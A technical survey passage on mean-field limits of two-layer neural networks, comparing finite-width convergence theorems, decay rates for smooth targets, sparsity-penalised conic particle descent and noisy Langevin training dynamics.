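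*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) avoids both conditions with a different kind of proof. It bounds the expected training loss of deep networks of finite width, trained by gradient flow with added noise and a weight penalty. It assumes that the activation is smooth, and bounded in the last hidden layer, and that the first layer can distinguish the training inputs. If the inputs are well separated, the required width grows at least as the square of the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. The bound falls exponentially to a positive floor that depends on the noise and the width. But the proof does not compare the network with an infinite-width flow, so it cannot show that neurons converge to teachers.

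If the flow carried a constant fraction of the neurons exponentially close to a saddle before they escaped, tiny sampling errors would determine when and in which direction those neurons left. Glasgow and colleagues do not expect a network of polynomial width trained without noise to follow the limit in that case, though they speculate that a very small amount of noise might restore the agreement.

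## What happens when the target is not atomic or the assumptions fail

At least one assumption of the 2025 theorem fails when the teacher neurons form a circle, when the activations are mismatched, or when the target is a staircase function. In simulations, networks of ordinary width still follow the mean-field limit on these problems. Glasgow and Bruna's 2026 theorem drops the assumptions about atoms, symmetry and local convexity, but requires the loss to fall quickly, which tends to happen when the target distribution is smooth.

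### Six simulated problems

Nobody can train an infinite network, so Glasgow and colleagues used one with 65,536 neurons as a stand-in. They compared it with networks of 4,096 to 32,768 neurons. Each smaller network started from a subset of the large network's neurons and trained on the same 65,536 examples in the same batches. Each of its neurons therefore had a counterpart in the large network, and any difference between the two came from the width.

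| Problem | Input dimension | Target | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 32 | $\mathrm{He}_4(x_1)$ | $\mathrm{He}_4$ |
| Mismatched activation | 32 | $0.8\,\mathrm{He}_4(x_1)+0.6\,\mathrm{He}_6(x_1)$ | $\mathrm{He}_4+\mathrm{He}_6$ |
| Four-bit parity | 32 | $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, with inputs $\pm1$ | Smoothed ReLU |
| Circle | 64 | Average of $\mathrm{He}_4(w\cdot x)$ over a circle of teachers | $\mathrm{He}_4$ |
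| Six random teachers | 64 | Average of six $\mathrm{He}_4$ teachers | $\mathrm{He}_4$ |
| Staircase | 64 | $0.25\,x_1+0.75\,x_1x_2x_3x_4$, with inputs $\pm1$ | Smoothed ReLU |

Glasgow and colleagues looked for a target on which finite networks depart from the limit but did not find one. On all six problems, the mean squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as $1/m$, starting from the smallest width. To their surprise, it also shrank almost steadily during training. The square of the average coupling error also fell like $1/m$, but grew roughly in proportion to training time.

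For a wide enough network, the average coupling error is provably at most of order $J_{\max}\,t$ times the largest output error so far, plus sampling terms. This bound would allow the distance between paired neurons to grow in proportion to $t$, but in the simulations the distance grew more slowly, roughly like $\sqrt t$.

The design accounts for some of the decline with width. The mean squared difference between the average of $m$ randomly chosen neurons and the average of all $M$ neurons they are drawn from is proportional to $1/m-1/M$. With $M=65{,}536$, this falls by a factor of 15 between $m=4{,}096$ and $m=32{,}768$, while $1/m$ falls by a factor of only 8. So if the true error were exactly proportional to $1/m$, we would expect the measured error to decline slightly faster than $1/m$.

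For the single teacher, the smallest network had 4,096 neurons, while the 2025 theorem requires roughly $10^{78}$. But Glasgow and colleagues did not vary the dimension systematically, so the simulations cannot show that the required width grows only polynomially with $d$. They conjecture that it does, and that both errors are bounded by a polynomial in $d$ and $t$, divided by $m$. The comparison would also not reveal any departure from the limit that is common to all widths up to 65,536.

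### A target that no network can fit

The mismatched problem is further from the theory than its name suggests, because no distribution of unit-length neurons can fit the target exactly. Let $\alpha$ be a neuron's alignment with the teacher direction. Matching the degree-4 part of the target requires the average of $\alpha^4$ over the neurons to be 0.8, and matching the degree-6 part requires the average of $\alpha^6$ to be 0.6. But if the average of $\alpha^4$ is 0.8, the average of $\alpha^6$ must be at least $0.8^{3/2} \approx 0.72$. The loss therefore levels off above zero at any width.

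The 2026 theorem also does not cover this problem, because it requires the loss to reach zero. Finite networks still followed the wide one closely. The 2025 proof needs a bound on the rank of $H_\infty$ that does not depend on the dimension. The bound is of order $d^4$ for this target and 1 for the single teacher. Glasgow and colleagues saw no connection between the size of this bound and how well finite networks followed the limit.

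### A theorem based on the speed of convergence

The 2026 theorem concerns the output only. Glasgow and Bruna assume that the integral $S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{L(\rho_t)}\,dt$ is finite, that the activation is smooth, that the data have light tails, and that the neurons start in a bounded region. The neurons can live on the sphere or move freely in $\mathbb{R}^d$. With high probability, the finite network's output then stays close to the mean-field output for all time:

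$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big(f_{\hat\rho_t}(x)-f_{\rho_t}(x)\big)^2\lesssim e^{4C_{\rm reg}S}\Big(\frac dm\Big)^{1/3},$$

up to factors polynomial in $S$, $C_{\rm reg}$ and $\log(dm)$. (The summary version of the theorem prints $d^{1/3}/m$, but the proof gives $(d/m)^{1/3}$.)

The bound improves when the loss falls faster. Suppose that $L(\rho_t)\le1$ during a burn-in period of length $B$ and $L(\rho_t)\le(t+1-B)^{-c}$ afterwards, with $c>2$. For large enough $m$, the bound becomes

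$$\Big(e^{20C_{\rm reg}(B+c/(c-2))}\,\frac dm\Big)^{\min(c,6)/6}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A separate argument covers $c=2$, where $S$ is infinite but the integral grows only logarithmically.

| Loss decay | Squared output error, without constants | Factor in width that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-2}$ | $(d/m)^{1/(3+5C_{\rm reg})}$ | At least 256 |
| $t^{-3}$ | $(d/m)^{1/2}$ | 4 |
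| $t^{-4}$ | $(d/m)^{2/3}$ | 2.8 |
| $t^{-6}$ or faster | $d/m$ | 2 |

The theorem also covers a finite training set and gradient descent with discrete steps. With $n$ examples and step size $\eta$, the squared error gains terms of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt\eta$, again omitting constants and logarithms.

The exactly solvable example on the circle shows which problems have a finite $S$. There $(r-z_t)\,dt=dz_t/(1-z_t^2)$, so for a target of strength $r<1$

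$$S=\frac1{\sqrt2}\int_0^r\frac{dz}{1-z^2}=\frac{\operatorname{artanh}r}{\sqrt2}.$$

For $r=1/2$, where the limit is smooth, $S$ is about 0.39. As $r$ approaches 1, where the limit becomes atomic, $S$ goes to infinity.

The required width depends on the burn-in period $B$ through the factor $e^{20C_{\rm reg}B}$. This factor is polynomial in $d$ only if $B$ is at most of order $\log d$, as it is for information exponent 2. With exponent 3 or more, neurons typically take a time that grows as a power of $d$ to leave the equator, so the required width becomes exponential. The newer theorem therefore does not replace the 2025 theorem, which was designed for such long plateaus.

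The result for $c=2$ does seem to cover one atomic problem that the 2025 theorem leaves out, a single teacher with information exponent 2. The heuristic estimate of the loss there is $1/(4t^2)$ after a burn-in of order $\log d$. But the guarantee is very weak. For $\sigma=h_2$, the paper's conditions on the kernel force $C_{\rm reg}$ to be at least 44, so the guaranteed error falls no faster than $m^{-1/223}$. The constants in the other cases are also exponential in $C_{\rm reg}$. Like its predecessor, this theorem shows that polynomial width is enough, but it doesn't indicate how wide a real network should be.

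### Why outputs stay close while neurons drift apart

The local Hessian is at most $C_{\rm reg}\sqrt L$, so it can magnify a neuron's error by at most $e^{C_{\rm reg}S}$ over all of training. The integral condition therefore implies the bound on $J_{\max}$ that the 2025 theorem has to assume. The remaining error comes from sampling the starting positions, and it settles to a constant push of order $1/\sqrt m$ on each neuron.

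Glasgow and Bruna use two small linear examples to show what a constant push can do. Both concern the system

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=-HX+e,\qquad X_0=0,$$

where $X$ stands for the coupling errors, $H$ for the interaction Hessian at the end of training, and $e$ for the push. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a unit displacement changes the output by $\sqrt\lambda$. The push comes from a sampling error in the output, of size $\varepsilon\approx1/\sqrt m$, so its strength along that eigenvector is at most $\sqrt\lambda\,\varepsilon$. Directions that barely affect the output also receive barely any push.

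Their first example takes the largest push allowed and solves for the displacement:

$$X_t=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big).$$

The displacement approaches $\varepsilon/\sqrt\lambda$, which grows without bound as $\lambda$ goes to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it approaches 0.01 for $\lambda=1$ and 10 for $\lambda=10^{-6}$.

The second example measures the effect of the same displacement on the output, which is

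$$\sqrt\lambda\,X_t=\varepsilon\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

It never exceeds 0.01 for either eigenvalue. Neurons can move far only in directions where their movement hardly matters.

The same linear system reproduces both patterns from the 2025 simulations. At a fixed time $t$, the displacement is largest when $\lambda$ is about $1.26/t$, where it reaches about $0.64\,\varepsilon\sqrt t$. The squared coupling error can therefore grow in proportion to $t/m$ but no faster. The displacement also counteracts the sampling error in the starting positions that caused it, so the total output error along the eigenvector is $\varepsilon e^{-\lambda t}$, which shrinks steadily. The system ignores the local Hessian and treats $H$ as constant, so this is a plausible explanation of the simulations, not a proof.

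How far neurons can drift depends on the small eigenvalues of $H$. If the limit has finitely many atoms, $H$ has finitely many distinct eigenvalues, and the smallest non-zero one limits the drift. If the neurons and the inputs both fill open regions and the activation is analytic but not a polynomial, $H$ has infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, which accumulate at zero. Glasgow and Bruna conclude that a uniform-in-time bound on neuron positions may not exist in such cases.

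In 2020, Chen, Rotskoff and co-authors had already shown how to control the output over long training times when the loss falls like $t^{-4}$. Their result takes the width to infinity before the training time, which removes all second-order effects, and its constant depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. Glasgow and Bruna point out that this eigenvalue may depend on the dimension or the number of examples. Their own bound doesn't involve the eigenvalue, but it requires the loss to fall like $t^{-6}$ for the full $1/m$ rate.

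### Where the exponent comes from

This limitation arises because the error equation is only approximately linear. Its second-order terms grow with the coupling errors, and the proof can control them only up to a time $t^*$ of order $(m/d)^{1/6}$. With a million neurons per input dimension, that is about 10 units of time, and the constants shorten it further.

After $t^*$, the proof stops following the neurons and uses the fact that gradient flow never increases the finite network's loss. Write $\|g\|$ for the root-mean-square of $g(x)$ over the inputs. Then for every $t\ge t^*$

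$$\|f_{\hat\rho_t}-f_{\rho_t}\|\le\|f_{\hat\rho_{t^*}}-f_{\rho_{t^*}}\|+2\sqrt{L(\rho_{t^*})}.$$

If the loss falls like $t^{-c}$, then $L(\rho_{t^*})$ is of order $(d/m)^{c/6}$, with the same exponent $c/6$ as in the theorem. When $c \ge 6$, this term is no larger than the sampling error $d/m$, so faster decay gives no further improvement.

The bound holds up to $t^*$ because the finite network's output follows the infinite network's, but after $t^*$ only because both outputs are close to the target. This difference does not matter for the loss, but it means the theorem would still hold if the finite network reached the target by another route late in training.

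### How fast smooth targets converge

Whether the theorem applies depends on how fast the infinite-width loss falls. Chizat and colleagues have computed this rate for smooth targets. Their kernels on the torus have an order $s$, with larger $s$ meaning a smoother kernel. An error in the density at frequency $k$ contributes to the loss with weight $|k|^{-2s}$, so errors in fine detail barely affect the loss when the kernel is smooth.

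The rate is easiest to derive when the target is uniform and the population is already close to it. The error at frequency $k$ then decays like $\exp(-(2\pi|k|)^{-(2s-2)}t)$. By time $t$, the frequencies well below $t^{1/(2s-2)}$ have gone. If the initial density has $\gamma$ square-integrable derivatives, what is left at frequency $k$ and above contributes at most about $|k|^{-2(\gamma+s)}$ to the loss. Substituting $|k|\approx t^{1/(2s-2)}$ gives

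$$L\lesssim t^{-(\gamma+s)/(s-1)}.$$

Chizat and colleagues prove this rate for $s>1$ and $\gamma>d/2$, for positive targets that have $\gamma+s$ derivatives and need not be uniform. They also show that the exponent cannot be improved when the target is uniform.

The loss falls faster than $t^{-2}$ when $\gamma>s-2$. For a fixed $\gamma$, a smoother kernel makes convergence slower, and the exponent approaches 1 as $s$ grows. The two papers' results are therefore in tension, because the finite-width theorem needs a smooth kernel, which delays the correction of fine detail. If the density is sufficiently smooth, the kernel can meet the theorem's requirement and the loss can still fall faster than $t^{-2}$.

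For ReLU networks with both layers trained and inputs spread evenly over the sphere, their second theorem gives a loss of order

$$t^{-(1+2\gamma/d)},$$

where $\gamma$ now counts the derivatives of the target density. On the circle, where $d=2$, this is $t^{-(\gamma+1)}$. The theorem requires an even $d$ and $\gamma\ge d/2+1$, so whenever it applies the loss falls at least as fast as $t^{-(2+2/d)}$ and $S$ is finite. In high dimension this is a demanding condition, since inputs in 128 dimensions require 65 derivatives.

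Both theorems are local, meaning they apply only when the initial loss is already small. Chizat and colleagues suspect that a restriction like this is necessary, since small ReLU networks can have strict local minima. But in their one-dimensional experiments, training always reached the target even when it started further away than the theorems allow. These experiments included 800-neuron ReLU students learning from 800-neuron teachers.

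The target density must also be positive everywhere. Convergence is normally exponential for the kernel with $s=1$, but in their simulations it was no longer exponential when the target had empty regions, and the population's lowest density fell only like $1/t$. The density bounds derived earlier imply that even a smooth target cannot satisfy the condition of the 2026 theorem if it forces uniformly initialised neurons to vacate part of the sphere.

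### Testing the decay rate

Glasgow and Bruna measured the decay in ReLU networks of 32,768 neurons, training both layers for 512 units of time on 1,024 examples. Their targets depend on a single input coordinate and have four levels of smoothness $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the number of derivatives the target's neuron density has when $d=2$. They tracked $\int_0^t\sqrt{L(\rho_s)}\,ds$ to see whether it levels off.

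| Smoothness $\gamma$ | Loss predicted for $d=2$ | Observed integral, $d=2$ | Observed integral, $d=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $t^{-2}$ | Keeps growing | Levels off |
| 2 | $t^{-3}$ | Levels off | Levels off |
| 4 | $t^{-5}$ | Levels off | Levels off |
| 8 | $t^{-9}$ | Levels off | Levels off |

The results for $d=2$ agree with the predicted rates. The value $\gamma=1$ is just outside the hypotheses of the ReLU theorem, but the formula gives exactly the rate at which the integral diverges logarithmically.

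The results for $d=128$ are better than the general formula suggests. With these values of $\gamma$, it gives exponents between 1.02 and 1.13, far too small for the integral to converge. But the formula has to cover every target density of a given smoothness, and these targets vary in only one direction. The smoothness level also refers to the two-dimensional version of the problem, so it may not describe a neuron density in 128 dimensions.

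A finite run cannot prove that an integral over infinite time converges, and ReLU is not smooth enough for the 2026 theorem. These experiments also test only the theorem's hypothesis. Doubling the width, doubling the number of examples or halving the step size changed the curves very little. But Glasgow and Bruna did not measure how the output error depends on width, whereas the 2025 simulations did.

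The singular target for which convergence was too slow comes from the separate experiment on the two-dimensional sphere, where Glasgow and Bruna solved the continuity equation on a grid. This simulates the infinite network directly, without sampling neurons.

### Atomic and smooth targets compared

The two finite-width theorems rely on opposite behaviour near the target. When the target is atomic, the error fades slowly and keeps correcting each neuron's position. This correction disappears quickly if the target is smooth, but so does the instability.

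| | Finitely many teachers | Smooth, positive target density |
|---|---|---|
| Loss decay (smooth kernel, atomless start) | No faster than about $t^{-2}$ | Can be faster than $t^{-2}$ |
| Integral $S$ | Infinite | Finite if the loss falls fast enough |
| What limits the growth of errors | Local pull and the stability assumptions | Total magnification of at most $e^{C_{\rm reg}S}$ |
| What the theorem tracks | Every neuron, and hence the output | The output only |
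| Training time covered | Until the loss reaches a chosen $\delta^2$ | Unlimited |
| Initial plateau allowed | Polynomial in $d$ | Of order $\log d$ |
| Squared output error | $1/m$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $t$ | $(d/m)^{\min(c,6)/6}$ times a constant |
| Symmetry assumption | Yes | No |

Many problems fit neither column. Teachers spread along a curve make $S$ infinite but do not produce the local pull that atoms do. Training on a smooth target with a high information exponent may eventually converge quickly, but only after a plateau too long for the 2026 theorem to cover. The 2025 simulations included two problems that fit neither column, the circle and the mismatched activation, and on both a few thousand neurons were enough to follow the wider network.

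## How output weights, regularisation and noise change the result

Under gradient flow with fixed output weights and no penalty or noise, neurons near a teacher neuron contract towards it slowly because the error that drives them fades. A sparsity penalty on trainable output weights keeps part of that error in place, which makes the contraction exponential. Training the output weights can also make the infinite-width limit describe networks of realistic width poorly. Added noise replaces the atoms with peaks of finite width.

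### Neurons with adjustable mass

Chizat (2020), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, gives each neuron a mass as well as a position. A network is then a non-negative measure $\mu$ on the sphere, whose total mass can change during training. For the squared loss, the objective is

$$J(\mu)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}(f_\mu(x)-f^*(x))^2+\lambda\,\mu(\mathbb{S}^{d-1}),\qquad\lambda>0.$$

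The penalty increases with total mass and favours measures with few atoms, as the lasso penalty in regression favours few non-zero coefficients. Chizat's theory covers any smooth convex loss and any compact manifold of positions. It also covers negative output weights if one uses two copies of the manifold, one for each sign.

Adding a little mass at $w$ changes the objective at the rate

$$J'_\mu(w)=\lambda-\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x)-f_\mu(x))\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big].$$

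Give neuron $i$ the mass $r_i^2/m$. Conic particle gradient descent approximates the flow

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-2a\,r_i\,J'_\mu(w_i),\qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt}=-b\,P_{w_i}\nabla J'_\mu(w_i),$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the speeds of the two motions. A neuron gains mass exponentially where $J'_\mu$ is negative and loses it where $J'_\mu$ is positive. Its position moves at a speed that does not depend on its own mass, so a nearly massless neuron travels as fast as a heavy one. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ gives back the plain flow. The name comes from the geometry, which treats all neurons of zero mass as a single point, the tip of a cone over the sphere.

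A ReLU neuron with both layers trained is 2-homogeneous in its weights. For such neurons, conic descent is ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, apart from the difficulty caused by ReLU's kink.

### The dual function

A measure $\mu^*$ minimises $J$ exactly when $J'_{\mu^*}$ is non-negative everywhere and zero at every occupied position. An equivalent condition uses the dual function

$$\psi(w)=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(x)-f_{\mu^*}(x))\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big],$$

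which must never exceed 1 and must equal 1 wherever $\mu^*$ has mass. Without the penalty, a perfect fit makes the expectation zero for every $w$. With the penalty, the network stops short of a perfect fit, and the remaining error picks out the atoms.

Chizat's local analysis requires a unique minimiser with finitely many atoms that is also non-degenerate. For the squared loss, non-degeneracy means that

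- $\psi$ equals 1 only at the atoms;
- $\psi$ curves downwards in every direction at each atom;
- no small change to the atoms' masses and positions leaves the output unchanged to first order.

For example, if the teachers are orthogonal, $\sigma=h_4$ and opposite points count as one, the kernel between different teachers is zero. The penalty then lowers each teacher's mass separately, from $p_j$ to $\max(p_j-\lambda,0)$. If every $p_j$ exceeds $\lambda$, the dual function is $\sum_j(w\cdot w_j^*)^4$, which equals 1 only at the teachers. With $\lambda=0.05$, masses of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.85 and 0.05. With $\lambda=0.2$, the smaller atom disappears.

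For $\sigma=h_2$, the dual function is $\sum_j(w\cdot w_j^*)^2$. It equals 1 on the whole unit sphere in the span of the teachers, so non-degeneracy fails, as expected from the lack of identifiability.

The example also shows why Chizat's local result needs no symmetry. In the plain flow, the pull at a lighter teacher can vanish too early. At the optimum, the penalty leaves an unfitted mass of $\lambda$ at every surviving teacher, so the pull is the same at all of them, whatever their masses.

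### Why convergence becomes exponential

For a single teacher and $\sigma=h_k$ with even $k\ge4$, the optimal mass is $c^*=1-\lambda$. Suppose the neurons near the teacher have total mass $c$ and mean squared angle $s^2$, and let $e$ be the mass still near the equator. To leading order,

$$J-J^*\approx\tfrac12(c-c^*)^2+\tfrac12\lambda k\,c^*s^2+\lambda e.$$

Each kind of error decays exponentially at its own rate. The excess or shortfall of mass at the teacher decays at rate $4a(1-\lambda)$, the angles shrink at rate $b\lambda k$, and neurons still near the equator lose mass at rate $4a\lambda$. Unlike in the plain flow, a neuron's mass can decay to zero without the neuron moving.

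When $\lambda=0$ the term in $s^2$ disappears, and the slow power laws of the plain flow return.

Chizat proves the general version by expanding the objective in the mass, mean position and spread of the cluster at each atom. Near the optimum, the squared size of the gradient is at least proportional to $J-J^*$, and therefore

$$J(\mu_t)-J^*\le(J(\mu_0)-J^*)\,e^{-2c_0\min(a,b)\,t}$$

for some $c_0>0$. Gradient descent with small enough steps behaves in the same way, so reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The result holds for smooth and discrete measures alike, as long as the initial objective is close enough to its minimum.

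Accuracy here is measured on the penalised objective. In the single-teacher example, the network converges to $(1-\lambda)f^*$, which leaves a root-mean-square error of $\lambda$. Reducing this error to $\delta$ requires $\lambda\approx\delta$, and the contraction time is then of order $1/\delta$, up to a logarithm. The plain flow also takes time of order $1/\delta$ once all its neurons are near the teacher, so in that situation the penalty does not speed up fitting the target.

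Regularisation speeds up the convergence of positions. With $k=4$, $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, angles shrink by a factor of $e$ every 25 time units once the residual has settled. Reducing the typical angle from 1.4 to 0.06 degrees then takes about 80 time units. The plain flow reaches 1.4 degrees at time 100 and 0.06 degrees at about time 62,500.

Chizat finds the same dependence on $\lambda$ for signed measures in general. The curvature at the atoms is proportional to $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small, and the exponential rate is lost at $\lambda=0$. Proving even local convergence without non-degeneracy was an open problem when the paper appeared.

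Chizat's experiments agree with this picture. They covered sparse deconvolution, which recovers a few spikes from a blurred signal, and two-layer networks in 20 dimensions. Convergence was exponential whenever $\lambda$ was positive, and faster for larger $\lambda$. In the deconvolution problem with three spikes, three particles starting near the solution converged fastest. Adding one more particle slowed convergence to roughly the rate seen with 20 particles, because two particles at one spike can spread apart and only the weak local pull reduces that spread.

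### How many neurons the global result needs

The exponential phase starts only near the optimum. To get there from a spread-out start, Chizat's proof uses growth in mass more than movement. It requires $b/a$ to be small, so that positions barely change at first while neurons close to the future atoms gain mass and the others lose it. Three errors add up during this phase:

- the reweighting is incomplete, by about $\log(at)/(at)$;
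- the nearest starting neuron may be some distance from an atom;
- positions drift in the meantime, by an amount proportional to $bt$.

At time $1/\sqrt{ab}$ the total is small enough for the local result to take over.

The second error determines the width. On a manifold of dimension $D$, randomly sampling $m$ neurons leaves gaps of order $m^{-1/D}$, up to logarithmic factors. For inputs in 32 dimensions the sphere has dimension 31, so halving the gaps takes $2^{31}$ (about two billion) times as many neurons. Convex methods that place a grid over the manifold need computation of order $\epsilon^{-D}$ to reach accuracy $\epsilon$. Conic descent avoids this exponential dependence on $D$ as the target accuracy is tightened, but its initial width still depends exponentially on $D$.

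Chizat considers this dependence unavoidable for a problem this general. Minimising an arbitrary smooth function on a manifold is a special case, and without further information that requires searching the whole manifold. For neural networks, Chizat calls the global bounds "not useful", because the dimension is large and nobody knows how to check non-degeneracy in advance.

The single-teacher theorem of Glasgow and colleagues needs only polynomial width because the teacher attracts neurons from anywhere on the sphere. Chizat's proof cannot rely on neurons moving that far. Such movement seems to help in practice, since in the experiments $b/a$ affected speed but had no clear effect on success. Adding neurons did raise the success rate, even when there were already more neurons than atoms.

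### Stochastic and more general versions

Each step of conic descent compares every neuron with every other and uses all the data. *FastPart* (De Castro, Gadat and Marteau, 2023) replaces the full sums with random estimates. It draws one data point or a small batch, approximates the kernel using random features, and estimates the repulsion between neurons by sampling one or a few of them with probability proportional to mass. With $p$ neurons, this sampling of neurons alone reduces the computation for a gradient evaluation by a factor of about $p$.

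The total mass provably stays bounded during training, and the method provably converges globally at a rate of $\log(K)/\sqrt K$ after $K$ steps. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for exact gradients near the optimum. Random sampling does not reduce the number of neurons required for the guarantee, which still grows exponentially with the dimension.

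*Atomic Gradient Flows* (Amend, Carioni and Zemas, 2026) extends the idea from measures to other objects. A point mass is an extremal point of the set of measures with total variation at most one, meaning it is not a mixture of two other members of that set. For a different penalty, the particles are the extremal points of that penalty's unit ball. If the unknown is a function on an interval and the penalty is its total variation, each particle is a function with a single jump.

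They prove that minimisers of the $n$-particle problem approach those of the full problem as $n$ grows, provided the weights stay bounded. They also show that the particle flow is a gradient flow in a suitable Wasserstein space. It is not known whether the flow reaches a minimiser, so the framework does not yet have a counterpart to Chizat's exponential rate.

### Rare neurons that outgrow the rest

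Adjustable mass makes finite and infinite networks harder to compare. Glasgow and colleagues explain why for a single teacher with information exponent $k>2$, when neurons can grow without bound, either through their output weights or, if the activation is homogeneous, through their length. In an infinite network, a tiny fraction of neurons start unusually well aligned with the teacher. These neurons escape the equator early and then grow exponentially until they dominate the output, however few they are.

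The best starting alignment for this purpose balances two delays. Consider neurons with initial alignment $d^{-s}$, where $0<s<1/2$.

1. Their share of the population is about $\exp(-d^{1-2s}/2)$.
2. They reach the teacher after a time of order $d^{s(k-2)}$.
3. To make up for their small number, they have to grow by a factor of about $\exp(d^{1-2s}/2)$. An aligned neuron grows at a constant exponential rate, so this takes a time of order $d^{1-2s}$.

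The two times are equal when $s=1/k$, and both are then of order $d^{(k-2)/k}$. By that time the infinite network can have learned the target.

A network of polynomial width has no such neurons. The best aligned of its $m$ neurons starts with an alignment of only about $\sqrt{2\log m/d}$, so the network still takes the usual time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$, apart from powers of $\log m$. For $k=4$, the infinite network takes time of order $\sqrt d$ and the finite one takes time of order $d$. Between these times, the infinite network fits the target while the finite one is still near its starting error. The limit theorem for infinite width still holds, but a network must be exponentially wide to follow the limit at these times.

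The gap between infinite and finite networks becomes large only in very high dimension. Suppose that $k=4$ and an aligned neuron grows at rate 1. By the estimates above, with constants included, the infinite network takes about $\sqrt d/2$ time units and a network of a million neurons takes about $d/190+14$. These times are 50 and 66 units in 10,000 dimensions, but 5,000 and more than 500,000 units in $10^8$ dimensions.

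A penalty on total mass does not solve this problem. It makes all neurons lose mass at the same rate while near the equator and slightly slows their growth once aligned, so the rare neurons still arrive first and grow exponentially relative to the others. A cap on each neuron's weight would solve the problem, because an exponentially small share of the population could then contribute only an exponentially small part of the output. Glasgow and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the output weights and keeping neurons on the sphere. They see no obstacle to extending their results to fixed output weights that differ between neurons.

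### Noise turns atoms into peaks

Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to gradient descent. At each step of size $\eta$, every neuron moves down its potential and then takes an independent random step of variance $2\kappa\eta$ in each coordinate, where $\kappa$ is the temperature. Neurons usually range over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, so the objective also includes a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to stop them drifting away.

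In the infinite-width limit, noise adds a diffusion term to the continuity equation. With $V_\rho(w)=U(w)+\lambda\|w\|^2$ for the potential including the penalty,

$$\partial_t\rho=\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla V_\rho)+\kappa\Delta\rho=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla(V_\rho+\kappa\log\rho)\big).$$

This is the Wasserstein gradient flow of the objective

$$G_\kappa(\rho)=\tfrac12L(\rho)+\lambda\int\|w\|^2d\rho+\kappa\int\rho\log\rho,$$

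and along the flow

$$\frac{d}{dt}G_\kappa(\rho_t)=-\int\|\nabla(V_{\rho_t}+\kappa\log\rho_t)\|^2\,d\rho_t.$$

A stationary distribution must make the right-hand side zero, so $V_\rho+\kappa\log\rho$ must be constant. This gives the Gibbs form

$$\rho_\infty(w)\propto\exp\big(-V_{\rho_\infty}(w)/\kappa\big).$$

The formula defines $\rho_\infty$ only implicitly, because the potential depends on $\rho_\infty$ itself. But $G_\kappa$ is strictly convex in $\rho$, so the formula has at most one solution. The density is positive wherever the potential is finite, so $\rho_\infty$ has no atoms at any positive temperature.

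Near a minimum of a fixed potential with curvature $h$, the peak is roughly Gaussian with variance $\kappa/h$ in each direction. For a teacher the curvature is not fixed, because it is proportional to the residual. Take a single teacher with $\sigma=h_k$ and even $k\ge4$ on the sphere, where no ridge penalty is necessary. The curvature is $kR$, so the mean squared angle is about $(d-1)\kappa/(kR)$. A population with this spread leaves a residual of half of $k$ times the mean squared angle. Solving for $R$ gives, for small $\kappa$,

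$$R\approx\sqrt{\frac{(d-1)\kappa}{2}},\qquad \text{typical angle}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2R}{k}}.$$

The width of the peak is therefore proportional to $\kappa^{1/4}$, compared with $\kappa^{1/2}$ for a fixed potential. For $k=4$ in 32 dimensions, a temperature of $10^{-6}$ still spreads the neurons by about 2.5 degrees, and halving this angle requires a temperature 16 times lower.

### Exponential convergence and its price

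With noise, convexity in the distribution is enough for a global convergence rate. The missing ingredient is a log-Sobolev inequality. A distribution $\nu$ satisfies one with constant $c$ if, for every $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\le\frac1{2c}\int\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{\rho}{\nu}\Big\|^2d\rho,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Apply it to $\hat\rho_t\propto\exp(-V_{\rho_t}/\kappa)$, the Gibbs distribution of the current potential. Convexity of the loss gives $G_\kappa(\rho_t)-G_\kappa(\rho_\infty)\le\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\hat\rho_t)$. The dissipation formula gives

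$$\frac{d}{dt}G_\kappa(\rho_t)=-\kappa^2\int\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{\rho_t}{\hat\rho_t}\Big\|^2d\rho_t\le-2c\kappa\,\big(G_\kappa(\rho_t)-G_\kappa(\rho_\infty)\big),$$

so the objective converges at least as fast as $e^{-2c\kappa t}$ from any start. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat in independent work the same year, proved this result. It does not assume that the flow converges, unlike the noiseless theorem of Chizat and Bach.

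The constant $c$ has to work for every Gibbs distribution that can occur during training, and it becomes tiny at low temperature. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, give an explicit value for a two-layer network with bounded neurons,

$$c=\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa}\exp\Big(-\frac{M^2}{2\kappa\lambda}-\frac{4M}{\sqrt{2\kappa\lambda}}\Big),$$

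where $M$ bounds the force that the loss exerts on a neuron. With $M=\lambda=1$, the constant is about $2\times10^{-5}$ at $\kappa=0.1$ and $2\times10^{-32}$ at $\kappa=0.01$. The guaranteed time to converge, of order $1/(c\kappa)$, rises from about $6\times10^5$ to $5\times10^{33}$.

Part of this slowdown comes from the generality of the inequality. With one teacher and an even activation, the Gibbs distribution has peaks at $w^*$ and $-w^*$. A neuron takes time of order $e^{R/\kappa}$ to cross the equator between them. The network does not require such crossings, but the inequality must also hold for populations that start entirely at one peak.

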